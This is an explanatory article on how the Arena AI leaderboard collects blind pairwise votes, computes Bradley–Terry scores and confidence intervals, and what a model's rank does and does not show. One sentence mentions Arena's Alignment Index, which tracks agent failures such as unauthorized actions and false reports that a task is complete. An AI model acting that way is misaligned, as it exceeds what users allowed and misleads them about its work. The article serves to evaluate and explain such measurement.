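# Arena leaderboard rankings as evidence of AI capability, safety and fitness for use

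## How an arena leaderboard works and who relies on it

An arena leaderboard ranks AI models by the votes of people who compare two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best known is Arena, a free public website that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later renamed LMArena, then Arena. Most of the models on it are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. AI companies test new models there before release, reporters cite its rankings to say who is ahead, and some buyers use them to choose a model. What a model's rank shows about it is less settled than this wide use suggests, partly because of how people vote.

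### One battle

A visitor to Arena can type any request she likes, such as one for help writing a firm but polite letter to her landlord. The founding team left the prompt open to collect requests like the ones people make in everyday use (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled "Model A" and "Model B". If she cannot decide between them, she can continue the conversation with both before voting. She can vote for either answer, call the two equal, or reject both as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. Arena calls this exchange a "battle".

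The procedure has changed little since the start. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses a public log that begins with a battle on 24 April 2023. The "both are bad" button was added five days later.

Voting on Arena is optional. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) note in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* that the data therefore reflect people's decisions both to use Arena and to vote while there. In their sample of 128,317 English-language battles from 2024 and 2025, the left-hand answer won 34% of the time and the right-hand answer 35%. Voters declared a tie in 17% of battles and rejected both answers in 15%, so nearly a third of votes produced no winner.

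Arena pairs models at random, within limits set by the leaderboard's governing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026). Under the policy, at least one model in every battle must be publicly available, and at least a fifth of battles must involve only public models. New and leading models may appear more often, but the ranking calculation reweights battles so that appearing often does not by itself change a model's score. Arena lists a model only after it has at least 1,000 votes, and typically more. The model must also be publicly available through downloadable weights, a paid API for developers or a consumer service, with a limited exception for models about to launch. Unreleased models are also tested under codenames, and their makers see the results privately.

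### Which votes count

A vote counts toward the ranking only if the voter cast it while the models' names were hidden. Arena's *FAQ* describes two other modes. In Side by Side mode, the user chooses two named models, and Arena keeps the votes for research but excludes them from the rankings. In Direct mode, the user talks to one named model and doesn't vote.

Anonymity can also fail during a battle if a model's reply includes its own name or its maker's. Chiang and colleagues searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "OpenAI" and discarded the conversations that contained them. They also used OpenAI's moderation tool to flag unsafe content. It flagged 3% of requests, so by that measure only a small share of prompts would show how a model handles a dangerous request.

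In March 2026, Arena began turning a tenth of its direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted the resulting votes since 12 May. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), these battles include earlier conversation and tend to involve longer queries, harder prompts and coding. Arena drops battles in which the user skips the vote, so each remaining vote picks a winner. It also found two new biases in these battles and adjusts for both. Voters favored the model on the left, and a model had an advantage if the same company's model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Votes from late 2026 therefore differ somewhat from those in the 2024 data that much of the research on Arena uses.

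Arena uses the accepted votes to compute one score per model, then ranks the models by score. It computes the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired comparisons.

### From student project to company

Chatbot Arena began at Berkeley's Sky Computing Lab as one of several projects run by LMSYS, a research collective that had also built Vicuna, an early open chatbot. By January 2024 it had gathered about 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and 77% of the conversations were in English. In September 2024 it moved to its own site, which LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented as a step towards independence. The Berkeley researchers turned it into a business in spring 2025. McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that they had formed Arena Intelligence Inc., which traded as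 LMArena.

LMArena announced a first funding round of $100 million in May 2025 and another of $150 million on 6 January 2026. Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from the law firm that advised on the deal, gives the company's valuation as $1.7 billion, including the new money. Three weeks later the company shortened its name to Arena, saying it had outgrown the "LM", which stood for "language model".

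On 18 November 2026, the chat leaderboard, Text Arena, showed 9,191,536 votes and 422 models, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in first place (Arena, 2026). Four days later it listed 425 models. The votes are spread very unevenly across models. In Arena's table from about the same date, the top-ranked Google model had 4,273 votes, while an Anthropic model some 260 places lower had 194,909. Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in a June 2026 post, *$100M in eight months*, that Arena had over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations across all its leaderboards. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although the conversations presumably include direct chats that offered no vote.

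Arena now publishes many rankings, so "first on Arena" is incomplete without the name of the leaderboard. Besides Text Arena, the chat group has leaderboards for web search and for questions about images and documents. A code group covers web programming, where the main list is called WebDev, and other lists rank models that generate or edit images and video. Agent Arena, which opened on 4 June 2026, ranks models on multi-step work with tools. Unlike the other rankings, it is based largely on what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads the resulting file, expresses disapproval or has to try again. In October Arena added an Alignment Index, which uses the same sessions to track failures such as unauthorized actions and false reports that a task is complete.

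Others have copied the format. Copilot Arena shows programmers pairs of code completions in their editors, SciArena collects votes on answers to scientific questions, and *DSArena* (2026) extends the method to full data-analysis reports. Scale AI, a data-labeling company, launched a direct rival to LMArena in September 2025. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reported that the new leaderboard ranks models separately by voters' region, profession and age group.

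### Votes, answer keys and indexes

Chiang and colleagues classify their system, Chatbot Arena, and other evaluations by where the questions come from and what decides the result. MMLU, a long-standing multiple-choice exam for language models, has a fixed list of questions and an answer key. A weekly programming contest also has an answer key, but its questions are new each time. Chatbot Arena has new questions too, but it has no answer key, and a person's preference decides the result.

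Chiang and colleagues had good reasons to use crowd votes instead of a fixed exam. Exam questions can leak into a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memorization. Much of what people ask for, such as a letter to a landlord, has no correct answer to grade against. They also report that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

Voting has a drawback when a question has a correct answer, because nothing in a battle checks the replies against it. A visitor who asks about a drug interaction without knowing the answer can judge only how clear, complete and confident each reply looks. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a paper on leaderboard design, summarizes earlier criticism that preference votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly reflect factual correctness, honesty and safety. How much this matters in practice depends on how often voters notice errors,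 which cannot be determined from the arena's design alone.

Voters also lack the fixed standard of an exam. Chen and colleagues examined 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had stayed unchanged between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month as people became harder to please. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. The votes were therefore a steady guide to which of two answers people preferred, but they were poor evidence of whether either was good enough.

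A capability index combines the results of many scored tests into one number, without any voting. The version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that Fradkin and colleagues used is a weighted average of seven tests in subjects such as mathematics, science and programming. The Epoch Capabilities Index also puts results from many tests on one scale. Such an index depends on its tests' answer keys and on its makers' judgment about which tests to include.

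Users can prefer answers from models that score lower on the capability index. Fradkin and colleagues used Arena votes to estimate what individual users like, then simulated a service that chose among ten models' answers to suit each user and prompt. They predicted that users would prefer the service's choice to the answer from the most popular of the ten models 65% of the time. But the models it chose averaged 63 on the index, against 70 for the most popular model. The 65% figure comes from a statistical model rather than live users, and the ten models are now old. Still, the result suggests that an arena ranking doesn't measure the same thing as a capability index.

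### Who cites the ranks, and who pays for them

News coverage often makes no such distinction. When Microsoft introduced its MAI-1-preview model in August 2025, reports cited its thirteenth place on the leaderboard as a measure of where the company stood. A newsletter covered Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro that November under the headline *Google Dominates Arena Leaderboards (For the Moment)*. On 6 January 2026, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2026) listed the current model rankings in its story on Arena's funding and mentioned that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 there under the codename "summit" before release.

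Investors have gone further. Felicis, which co-led the January round, wrote that labs, enterprises and consumers see Arena as "the most reliable, independent, real-world signal of capability", and that customers use outside evaluation to guide high-stakes deployments. Andreessen Horowitz, another backer, tied its investment to the prospect of models reliable enough for hospitals and courts, and added that regulated industries were trying out private arenas. Both firms own part of Arena, so their statements are better evidence of what its backers hope a ranking can support than of what it does support.

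Arena's income comes from AI Evaluations, a service it introduced in September 2025 that sells detailed analyses of user feedback to AI labs, other enterprises and developers. Annualized revenue reached $30 million by December and passed $100 million by the following June. The Next Web (2026) reported that customers pay according to how much they use the service. The public leaderboard is free to read, but some of the companies whose models it ranks are Arena's paying customers.

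Arena's defenders see this as a way to keep a costly public service running. When it launched the paid product, LMArena promised to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, regardless of commercial interest. It has also published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, so outsiders can check the method but can't rerun it on every vote.

The best-known criticism, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, appeared in April 2025, before payments for Arena's paid product began that September. It describes undisclosed private testing that gave a handful of companies an advantage. The later payments cannot explain that finding, but they do give Arena a commercial reason to keep large labs content, which makes the criticism harder to dismiss with a promise of neutrality. The critics also have a stake, since the corresponding authors gave addresses at Cohere, an AI developer whose models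 appear on the leaderboard.

A rank measures a model's popularity among Arena's voters, but people usually want it to support one of three larger inferences. The first is that a high-ranked model is near the frontier of capability, meaning that it can do the hardest tasks any current model can do. That would require voters to bring such tasks to the site and recognize when a model has solved them. The second is that a high-ranked model is safe, which would require voters to penalize dangerous help and convincing falsehoods, even those that please them. The third is that a high-ranked model suits a particular enterprise, but the enterprise's documents, its budget and the consequences of an error may have little in common with those behind a typical voter's request.

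## What the score measures

Arena scores predict how people will vote when they compare answers from two models. The model with the higher score is expected to win more often, and the gap between the scores determines how much more often. Arena calculates these predictions with the Bradley-Terry formula, published in 1952.

### From votes to scores

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula for any contest in which judges compare two things at a time. Each competitor gets one number for its strength. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

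P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

The natural logarithm of A's odds of beating B, meaning A's wins per loss, is the difference between their strengths, a − b. Only this difference matters, so equal strengths give each side an even chance.

Nobody can observe these strengths directly, so Arena estimates them from the votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, logistic regression, a technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The votes can be arranged in a table with a row for each battle and a column for each model. In each row, the left-hand model gets +1, the right-hand model −1 and every other model 0. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand model won and 0 if it lost. The regression finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

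Extra columns can represent anything else that might sway a vote. The regression estimates how much each of these factors affects votes, so that they don't distort the models' estimated strengths. Arena gives this flexibility as one reason for choosing the method. It uses extra columns for style control and, since May 2026, for the two biases it found in battles that begin as direct chats.

Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess. It multiplies each strength by about 173.7, which is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, and adds the same constant to every model. On this scale, a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one, and the formula becomes

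P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Suppose A beats B in 60 of 100 battles, B beats C in 60 of 100, and there are no ties. Odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, correspond to a score gap of 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points. If B's score is 1,000, A's is 1,070 and C's is 930. Although A and C have never met, the 140-point gap between them predicts that A would win 69% of their battles.

If A and C do meet 100 times and A wins only 60, no three scores can reproduce all three results. The regression then gives compromise scores of 1,047 for A, 1,000 for B and 953 for C.

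| Pair | Actual result | Result the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60–40 | 57–43 |
| B against C | 60–40 | 57–43 |
| A against C | 60–40 | 63–37 |

The scores' predictions are a few votes off for every pairing, but they match each model's total wins. A won 120 of its 200 battles, and the scores predict 120. When every pair of models meets equally often, the model with more total wins always gets the higher score.

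### Why it is not an Elo rating

People often call arena scores "Elo ratings", after the system used in chess, as Chatbot Arena's early tables did. An Elo rating is a running total that changes after each game by K × (result − expected result), where K is a fixed step size. If K is 20, beating an equal opponent adds 10 points. Recent games count for more than old ones, which suits chess because players improve and decline.

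Chatbot Arena worked this way from its launch until December 2023. Chiang and colleagues found that the ratings were too unstable, and at first they recalculated them over 1,000 random orderings of the votes. They then switched to Bradley–Terry because Arena has every vote on file, so it can fit all the scores at once, and because most AI models stay the same after release. The order of the votes doesn't affect the new scores, and old votes count as much as recent ones.

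The switch works only if the model behind a name stays the same. Before the switch, the team had pooled the votes for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When the team separated them, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152, a gap that implies the older version would beat the newer one 57% of the time. The team could not tell whether voters really preferred the older version, because the mix of voters and prompts might have changed and the older version had not faced the newest models. The team also warned that a company can change a hosted model without notice.

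The order of votes no longer affects the scores, but the distribution of votes among models might. A University of Michigan news release (2025) describes a test in which researchers gave several rating systems part of two sets of crowd votes, then checked each system's rankings against the remaining votes. Bradley–Terry could be accurate, but only when the models had similar numbers of comparisons. Glicko, a system used in e-sports, gave more consistent results when the numbers were uneven, and on Arena they are very uneven. The reweighting in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's ranking software, should reduce the problem, although a model with few votes still has a less certain score.

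### What a gap means

The conversion formula turns any gap into an expected share of the votes. With ties counted as half a win for each side, the shares are:

| Score gap | Expected share for the higher-scored model |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 51% |
| 33 points | 55% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

On 18 November 2026, the top model on Text Arena scored 1,526 and the thirteenth-placed model scored 1,493. With that 33-point gap, the top model should win about 55 of 100 battles between the two.

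Even models of very different size and price can be closer than their ranks suggest. Another 2026 table, in which Arena compares models by price, lists Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's large models, at 1,506 and Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model that costs a tiny fraction as much, at 1,342. The 164-point gap implies that Gemma should win 28% of battles between them. If most requests are easy enough for both models, Gemma can win often without being able to do any of the hard ones, so a 28% win rate doesn't mean it can do 28% of what Claude can.

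The scale also has no natural zero. Adding 500 points to every score would leave every prediction unchanged, so a score of 1,500 is meaningful only in relation to the other scores. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo led the table in December 2023 with 1,217. In the table of 18 November 2026, the three OpenAI entries with GPT-4 Turbo's price have scores between 1,313 and 1,325 and rank between 258th and 278th. The model's score rose by about 100 points while its rank fell by more than 250 places, because the competitors and the calculation had changed.

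A score compares a model only with other models, so it cannot show whether the model's answers are good. The first-placed model might give excellent answers, or poor ones that are still better than the others'. If every model became equally more reliable, the win rates between them could stay the same, and so could the scores.

### How ties change the scores

The basic Bradley–Terry formula does not account for ties. Since switching to Bradley–Terry in 2023, Chatbot Arena has counted each tie as half a win and half a loss for both models. A tie pulls the two scores together because the stronger model gets less than its expected share of the win and the weaker one gets more.

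Arena also publishes a version of the table that leaves out ties. The two tables for 18 November show how much leaving out ties changes the results.

| Model's place with ties counted | Score with ties | Score without ties |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (Google) | 1,526 | 1,550 |
| 13th (Meta) | 1,493 | 1,509 |
| 262nd (Anthropic) | 1,322 | 1,262 |

Without ties, the scale stretches, so scores above about 1,445 rise and lower ones fall. The gap between the leader and the Meta model grows from 33 points to 41, which raises the leader's expected win rate only from 55% to 56%. The gap between the leader and the Anthropic model grows from 204 points to 288, which raises the leader's expected win rate from 76% to 84%. The order changes much less than the gaps do. Meta's model moves up one place to twelfth, and Anthropic's drops five places.

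The two versions measure slightly different things, so neither is wrong. The table without ties predicts how often voters will prefer the stronger model when they pick a winner. The table with ties also reflects how often voters see no difference, which matters to someone deciding whether a better model is worth paying more for.

The excluded ties seem to include votes that reject both answers. Leaving ties out removes 32% of the Anthropic model's votes, and Fradkin and colleagues found that ties and "both are bad" votes together made up the same share of their sample. If "both are bad" votes are treated as ties, a battle between two excellent answers and a battle between two useless ones affect the scores in the same way.

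### When a third model changes the order

Giving each model a single number is a strong assumption. If A's odds against B are 1.5, and B's odds against C are 1.5, the formula requires A's odds against C to be 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25. This product rule cannot represent a model that does unusually well against one rival, or a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

Adding a model to the leaderboard can change the true order of the others unless votes follow the product rule exactly. Suppose A and B are the only models, and A ranks first because it won 55 of their 100 battles. Then model C is added and plays 100 battles against each of them. C splits its battles with A 50–50 but loses to B 70–30. B now has 115 wins and A has 105, so B moves to the top, more than 20 points ahead of A. The scores then predict that B will win 53% of its battles against A, although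 A won 55% of them.

Fleisig and colleagues explain this behavior by linking Bradley–Terry rankings to the Borda count, an election method in which voters rank all the candidates. With six candidates, a voter's favorite gets six points, the next gets five, and so on. Ranking candidates by their total points is equivalent to ranking them by their average win rate, which is how often voters prefer a candidate to another, averaged over all the others. According to Fleisig and colleagues, a Bradley–Terry ranking implicitly does the same. In the example, B's average win rate is 57.5% and A's is 52.5%, so B ranks first even though voters prefer A when they compare the two directly.

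A model's score is most closely linked to its average win rate against the other models when every pair meets equally often. Arena's pairings are uneven, but the original calculation corrected for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely drawn pairs. The choice of models on the leaderboard can therefore affect the order of any two of them, even if nobody adds a model to change the order.

### A test on related models

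In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) examined how far real votes depart from the product rule in battles between nearly identical models, where an old theory predicted departures.

The theory goes back to criticism of the psychologist Duncan Luce's 1959 axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is available. In the best-known counterexample, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom implies that the commuter is still as likely to drive as to take the red bus, so each of the three options gets a third of the trips. In reality, the commuter would probably still drive half the time and split the other half between the two buses.

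A related problem arises when people compare two near-copies of a model. The copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so people judge them on the few details that differ. If one copy is better on those details, it should win more consistently than their overall scores would lead us to expect. AI companies release many near-copies, including dated versions of the same model and different sizes from one generation.

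The main test used 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. Before looking at any votes, Bakshi and colleagues labeled each pair of models as versions of one model, sizes within one generation, other models from the same lab, or unrelated. They dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 50 remaining votes, which left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs. They then fitted a separate multiplier on the score gap for each kind of related pair. A multiplier of 1 would mean that related pairs behave like unrelated ones. A multiplier of 1.37 means that the votes are as one-sided as the formula would predict for a gap 37% larger.

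| Relationship | Pairs in main test | Multiplier, 2023–24 (95% interval) | Multiplier, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.24 |
| Sizes in one generation | 49 | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.15 |
| Other models from the same lab | 119 | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.17 |

Meta's Llama 3 models illustrate the effect. The 70-billion-parameter version beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 battles with a winner. Their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%.

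The 2025 column comes from a smaller set of 135,634 votes on 53 newer models. Taken together, its three multipliers differ clearly from 1, but each is uncertain on its own. The multipliers also depend on how ties are counted. If each tie counts as half a win, as Arena's rule has it, the 2023–24 multipliers fall to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Related models tie more often, with 44% of votes between versions ending in a tie, compared with 35% for unrelated pairs. Counting those ties as half wins hides some of the one-sidedness.

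Timing doesn't seem to explain the effect. Arena shows models often when they are new, so the researchers checked unrelated pairs that had launched within two weeks of each other. Those pairs had a multiplier of 0.99. Similarity in wording and formatting did predict one-sided votes, and did so better than similarity in meaning.

Arena shows only two answers at a time, so its votes can test the product rule but not the full axiom. To test the axiom, Bakshi and colleagues had four language models choose among two or three answers to 200 Arena prompts. They compared sets that differed only in the third answer, which came from either a near-copy of one of the other two models or an unrelated model of similar strength. As in the bus example, the near-copy took votes mostly from the model it copied. The odds of a judge choosing the uncopied model over the copied one were about 11% higher with the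 near-copy in the set than with the unrelated model.

This second result is weaker evidence about people. When the researchers compared choices within the same prompt, the shift shrank to about 3%, and its interval included zero. In a separate set of human ratings, the bus effect was clear for only one pair, Anthropic's Claude 2.0 and 2.1.

The finding matters most to a company deciding whether to replace a model with its next version. On held-out votes from the 2024 log, the score gaps between related models were about 9% too small, measured in log-odds. Direct battles avoid this problem, and in simulations about 260 of them were enough to estimate the win rate between two related models to within about three percentage points.

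### When voters want different things

Another objection concerns differences between voters. One may want short answers and another thorough ones, or one may value caution where another wants creativity. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) argues that Arena's calculation treats all votes as if they came from one average person. It illustrates the problem with two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f.

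In the first population, 60% of users rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, from best to worst. The other 40% have exactly the opposite order. In the second population, there are ten groups of equal size with these preferences:

| Favorite | Share of users | Full orders, from best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | abcfde, aebfdc, adefcb, adefbc, acdfeb |
| b | 30% | bedfac, bcefad, bcefda |
| c | 20% | cbdfea, cdafbe |

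For any two models, the one earlier in the alphabet wins 60–40 in both populations. In the second, for example, six of the ten groups prefer a to b, and six prefer e to f. The Bradley–Terry calculation uses only these pairwise results, so it gives both populations the same scores and the same ranking, from a down to f. More votes would not distinguish the populations, because both have the same pairwise totals.

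If users try the leaderboard's top three models, everyone in the second population will find their favorite, because it is a, b or c. In the first population, 40% of users would be trying the three models they like least. A more useful top three for that population would include f, even though f loses to every other model by 60–40. The second population has no such reason to include f, since every user ranks it fourth.

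Haghtalab and colleagues turn this intuition into a test called local stability. A list of the top k models fails if more than 1/k of users prefer the same model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, 40% of users prefer f to all of a, b and c, which is above the one-third limit for a top three, so the list fails. A ranking passes only if its top one, top two, top three and so on all pass.

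Haghtalab and colleagues also looked for failures in a simulation based on Arena data. From the 2025 votes, they took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories. They treated each category as a cluster of users whose preferences centered on that category's ranking, and averaged five runs for each setting. When users within a cluster mostly agreed, the top four and top five of the overall Bradley–Terry ranking failed the test. With moderate disagreement, only the top five failed. With high disagreement, nothing failed, because there were no longer large groups with shared preferences.

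The simulation shows that such failures can occur in rankings like Arena's, but not that Arena's voters form such groups. The researchers chose the level of agreement themselves. They also assumed that people who send different kinds of prompts are different kinds of user, although the same person might ask for both a poem and help with code.

Their proposed replacement passed the test at every list length in the simulation. But it chooses each user's next comparison based on earlier answers, so Arena could not apply it to existing votes and would have to change how it collects new ones. The mathematical guarantee is also loose. For the ranking method with a proof, the limit on the share of dissatisfied users is about 64/k instead of 1/k, where k is the number of models in the list, so it is no limit at all for lists of 64 models or fewer.

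### The case for one score

A single score makes good use of limited data. The 422 models on Text Arena in mid-November 2026 form 88,831 possible pairs. If the site's 9.2 million votes were spread evenly, each pair would have about 103, enough to estimate a win rate only to within about ten percentage points. Many pairs have never been compared, because older models leave the site before newer ones arrive. With one score per model, a battle against any opponent helps place a model relative to all the others.

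The simplification also loses little accuracy in most battles. In Bakshi and colleagues' main test, unrelated models followed the product rule almost perfectly, and about 89% of votes were between unrelated models. More flexible methods, some with hundreds of additional parameters, improved predictions by 0.02% at most, and they did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs of models they had not been fitted to. One of them, a general preference model, can represent circular results, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It gained almost nothing, so such results are probably not a large feature of Arena votes.

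Correcting the scores for family relationships between models hardly changes the leaderboard. In the 2023–24 data, the largest change was 8 points, no model moved more than three places, and no two related models swapped order. The corrected and original rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, where 1 means an identical order. The single score is still a good measure of which model the average voter prefers.

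This evidence doesn't resolve Haghtalab and colleagues' objection. Their two populations produce identical pairwise results, so a method can predict those results perfectly without revealing that 40% of users in the first population dislike its top three models. Whether that matters depends on the decision. An organization that must give everyone in that population the same model has good reason to choose model a, which 60% of them like best. If it can offer two, it should offer models a and f, the first and last on the leaderboard.

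## What a rank means, and the case of thirteenth place

A rank shows the order of the scores but not the gaps between them, which predict votes. On the Text Arena table of 18 November 2026, 33 points separated first place from thirteenth, while the next 33 points down held fifty more models, from 14th place to 63rd. The gap between second and third was 11 points, larger than the 7 points between thirteenth and 22nd.

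### Confidence intervals and rank spreads

The thirteenth-placed model scored 1,493 ±6. Arena's table for that date names only companies, but the maker, price and score match Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. The ±6 is the margin of the score's confidence interval, which runs from 1,487 to 1,499 and reflects how much the score might vary with a different batch of votes. The interval's width roughly halves each time the number of votes quadruples. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, had 4,273 votes and a margin of 10 points, while the second-placed model had 20,779 votes and a margin of 5. The margin doesn't cover other things that might change a score, such as a change in what users ask.

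Arena also publishes a rank spread, the best and worst places a model could hold given all the confidence intervals. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above this model's. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of this model's interval.

Six models had intervals entirely above 1,499, the top of Muse Spark 1.2's interval, so it could be seventh at best. Counting those six, 25 models had intervals reaching above 1,487, the bottom of its interval, so it could be 26th at worst. These were the twelve models ahead of Muse Spark, the twelve directly behind it, and a Xiaomi model in 31st place. The Xiaomi model scored only 1,480, but it had few votes and a margin of 9 points, so its true score might be as high as 1,489. The five models just ahead of it had more votes and narrower intervals, which did not reach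 above 1,487. Although Muse Spark was listed thirteenth, it could therefore have ranked anywhere from 7th to 26th.

The spread is a cautious measure because its best rank assumes that the model's true score is at the top of its interval while every other model's is at the bottom, which is unlikely. A direct comparison can sometimes show a difference between two models even when their intervals overlap. Claude Fable 5.1, in seventh place, scored 1,502 ±5, nine points more than Muse Spark. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error on the difference is √(5² + 6²), or about 8 points, so the lead is probably real.

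Arena's definition of a tie is looser still: two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap. The leader's spread was 1 to 3, and that of Claude Opus 5.5, in fourth place, was 3 to 10. They count as tied because either could be third, even though the bottom of the leader's score interval was three points above the top of Claude's.

On either test, the leader was clearly ahead of thirteenth place, but not by much. Its expected win rate was 55%, though given the two margins of error it could be from 53% to 56%.

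### How places move while scores hardly do

A model can drop many places even when voters' opinion of it hasn't changed. The following examples come from Arena's own tables and from two sites that copied them. One is *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The other is Cherry Studio's *Model Rankings*, an undated copy of the text table, made in December 2025 or later judging by the models it lists.

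| Model | Earlier place and score | Later place and score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1st, 1,507 ±5 (7 September 2026) | 6th, 1,504 ±4 (23 November 2026) |
| Muse Spark 1.2 (Meta) | 5th, 1,499 ±10 (7 September 2026) | 15th, 1,493 (22 November 2026) |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 24th, 1,485 ±10 (16 November 2026) | 29th, 1,482 ±8 (23 November 2026) |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 61st, 1,402 ±4 (undated) | 163rd, 1,402 ±4 (18 November 2026) |

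Claude Fable 5 lost first place because five higher-scoring models had joined the table since early September. Its own score fell by three points, which changes the expected result of fewer than one battle in 200. Muse Spark 1.2 slipped from thirteenth to fifteenth in four days, though its score did not change, as Arena added two higher-scoring models, Gemini 4 Neon and Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's 2024 model o1 fell 102 places with no change in its score.

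Kimi K3.1 Pro fell five places in a week. Three new models entered above it, and a few close neighbors overtook it. One of those neighbors, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, scored 1,484 in both weeks. Kimi's rank spread had been 9 to 50, so a move of five places was well within the uncertainty. IT之家 regularly notes that gaps within the margin of error count as ties, yet it still reports how many places each model rose or fell that week. A model's score and margin of error are better evidence than its rank of whether the model has changed.

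### When one company fills many places

Google, Meta and Anthropic held all of the first 19 places on 18 November, and Anthropic held seven of the first 13. One company can hold several places because Arena ranks every version of a model separately, and companies often leave older versions available when they release new ones.

Arena also lists some models more than once at different effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was sixth at its "high" setting and eleventh without it, and Claude Opus 4.7 was eighth with it and twelfth without it. If Arena had listed each of them once, at its better score, Muse Spark 1.2 would have been eleventh instead of thirteenth with the same votes.

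Ranking companies by their best model gives a very different picture:

| Place among companies | Company | Place of its best model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Google | 1st | 1,526 |
| 2nd | Meta | 3rd | 1,511 |
| 3rd | Anthropic | 4th | 1,507 |
| 4th | Moonshot | 20th | 1,487 |
| 5th | OpenAI | 23rd | 1,485 |
| 10th | SpaceXAI | 40th | 1,475 |
| 13th | Tencent | 77th | 1,454 |

OpenAI ranked 23rd when counting by model and fifth when counting by company. The model in thirteenth place belonged to the second-ranked company, while the company in thirteenth place had its best model at 77th.

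The list of models is useful for choosing a model because each row is an option, though some rows are the same product at a different setting. To compare Meta with OpenAI, the list of companies is better, but it is biased toward companies with many entries, since each entry is another chance of a luckily high score.

### Microsoft's debut in August 2025

Thirteenth place drew attention in August 2025 because Microsoft held it. The company had largely relied on OpenAI's models for the AI features in its products, according to OODA Loop's *Microsoft starts testing AI model that could escalate competition with OpenAI*, which carries the opening of CNBC's report. Goldman and Kahn (2025) later reported in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that the companies' agreement had also limited how large a model Microsoft could train.

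On 28 August 2025, Microsoft AI's *Two in-house models in support of our mission* introduced a speech model and MAI-1-preview, the division's first general-purpose model trained entirely in-house. Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It said the model was for consumers who wanted something that followed instructions and gave helpful answers to everyday queries. Microsoft planned to try it on certain text tasks in its Copilot assistant over the following weeks, while continuing to use models from its partners and the open-source community.

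The announcement invited people to try the model on LMArena, as Arena was then called. Arena added the model to the text leaderboard the same day, so at least some of the votes behind its initial rank must have been cast before the announcement.

Pedchenko's *Microsoft is testing an entirely proprietary AI model*, which drew on a CNBC report, placed the model thirteenth among text models that Thursday. Çelebi's *Microsoft trained MAI-1 on 15,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs* (2025) also placed it thirteenth and named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI as companies with higher-ranked models. Dan Cleary, founder of the software company PromptHub, placed it fifteenth, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, but wrote "13th" in the same article's summary. He may have checked the leaderboard twice, since places could easily change within days.

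Thirteenth place also meant something different then. Until November 2025, a model's published rank was one plus the number of models clearly above it, which is now the best end of its rank spread. Models could share a place, and in October 2025 LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* showed four tied for first and five tied for second. A month before Microsoft's debut, LMArena changed its calculation in a way that widened the intervals, and warned readers to expect more ties.

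The old rule favored models with few votes, because fewer votes produce a wider interval, which leaves fewer rivals clearly above the model. In a smaller LMArena table from November 2025, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4.1 both scored 1,402, but GLM-4.5V ranked fifth with 192 votes and GPT-4.1 ranked nineteenth with 2,435. MAI-1-preview, with 789 votes, ranked fourteenth, five places above GPT-4.1, despite scoring three points less.

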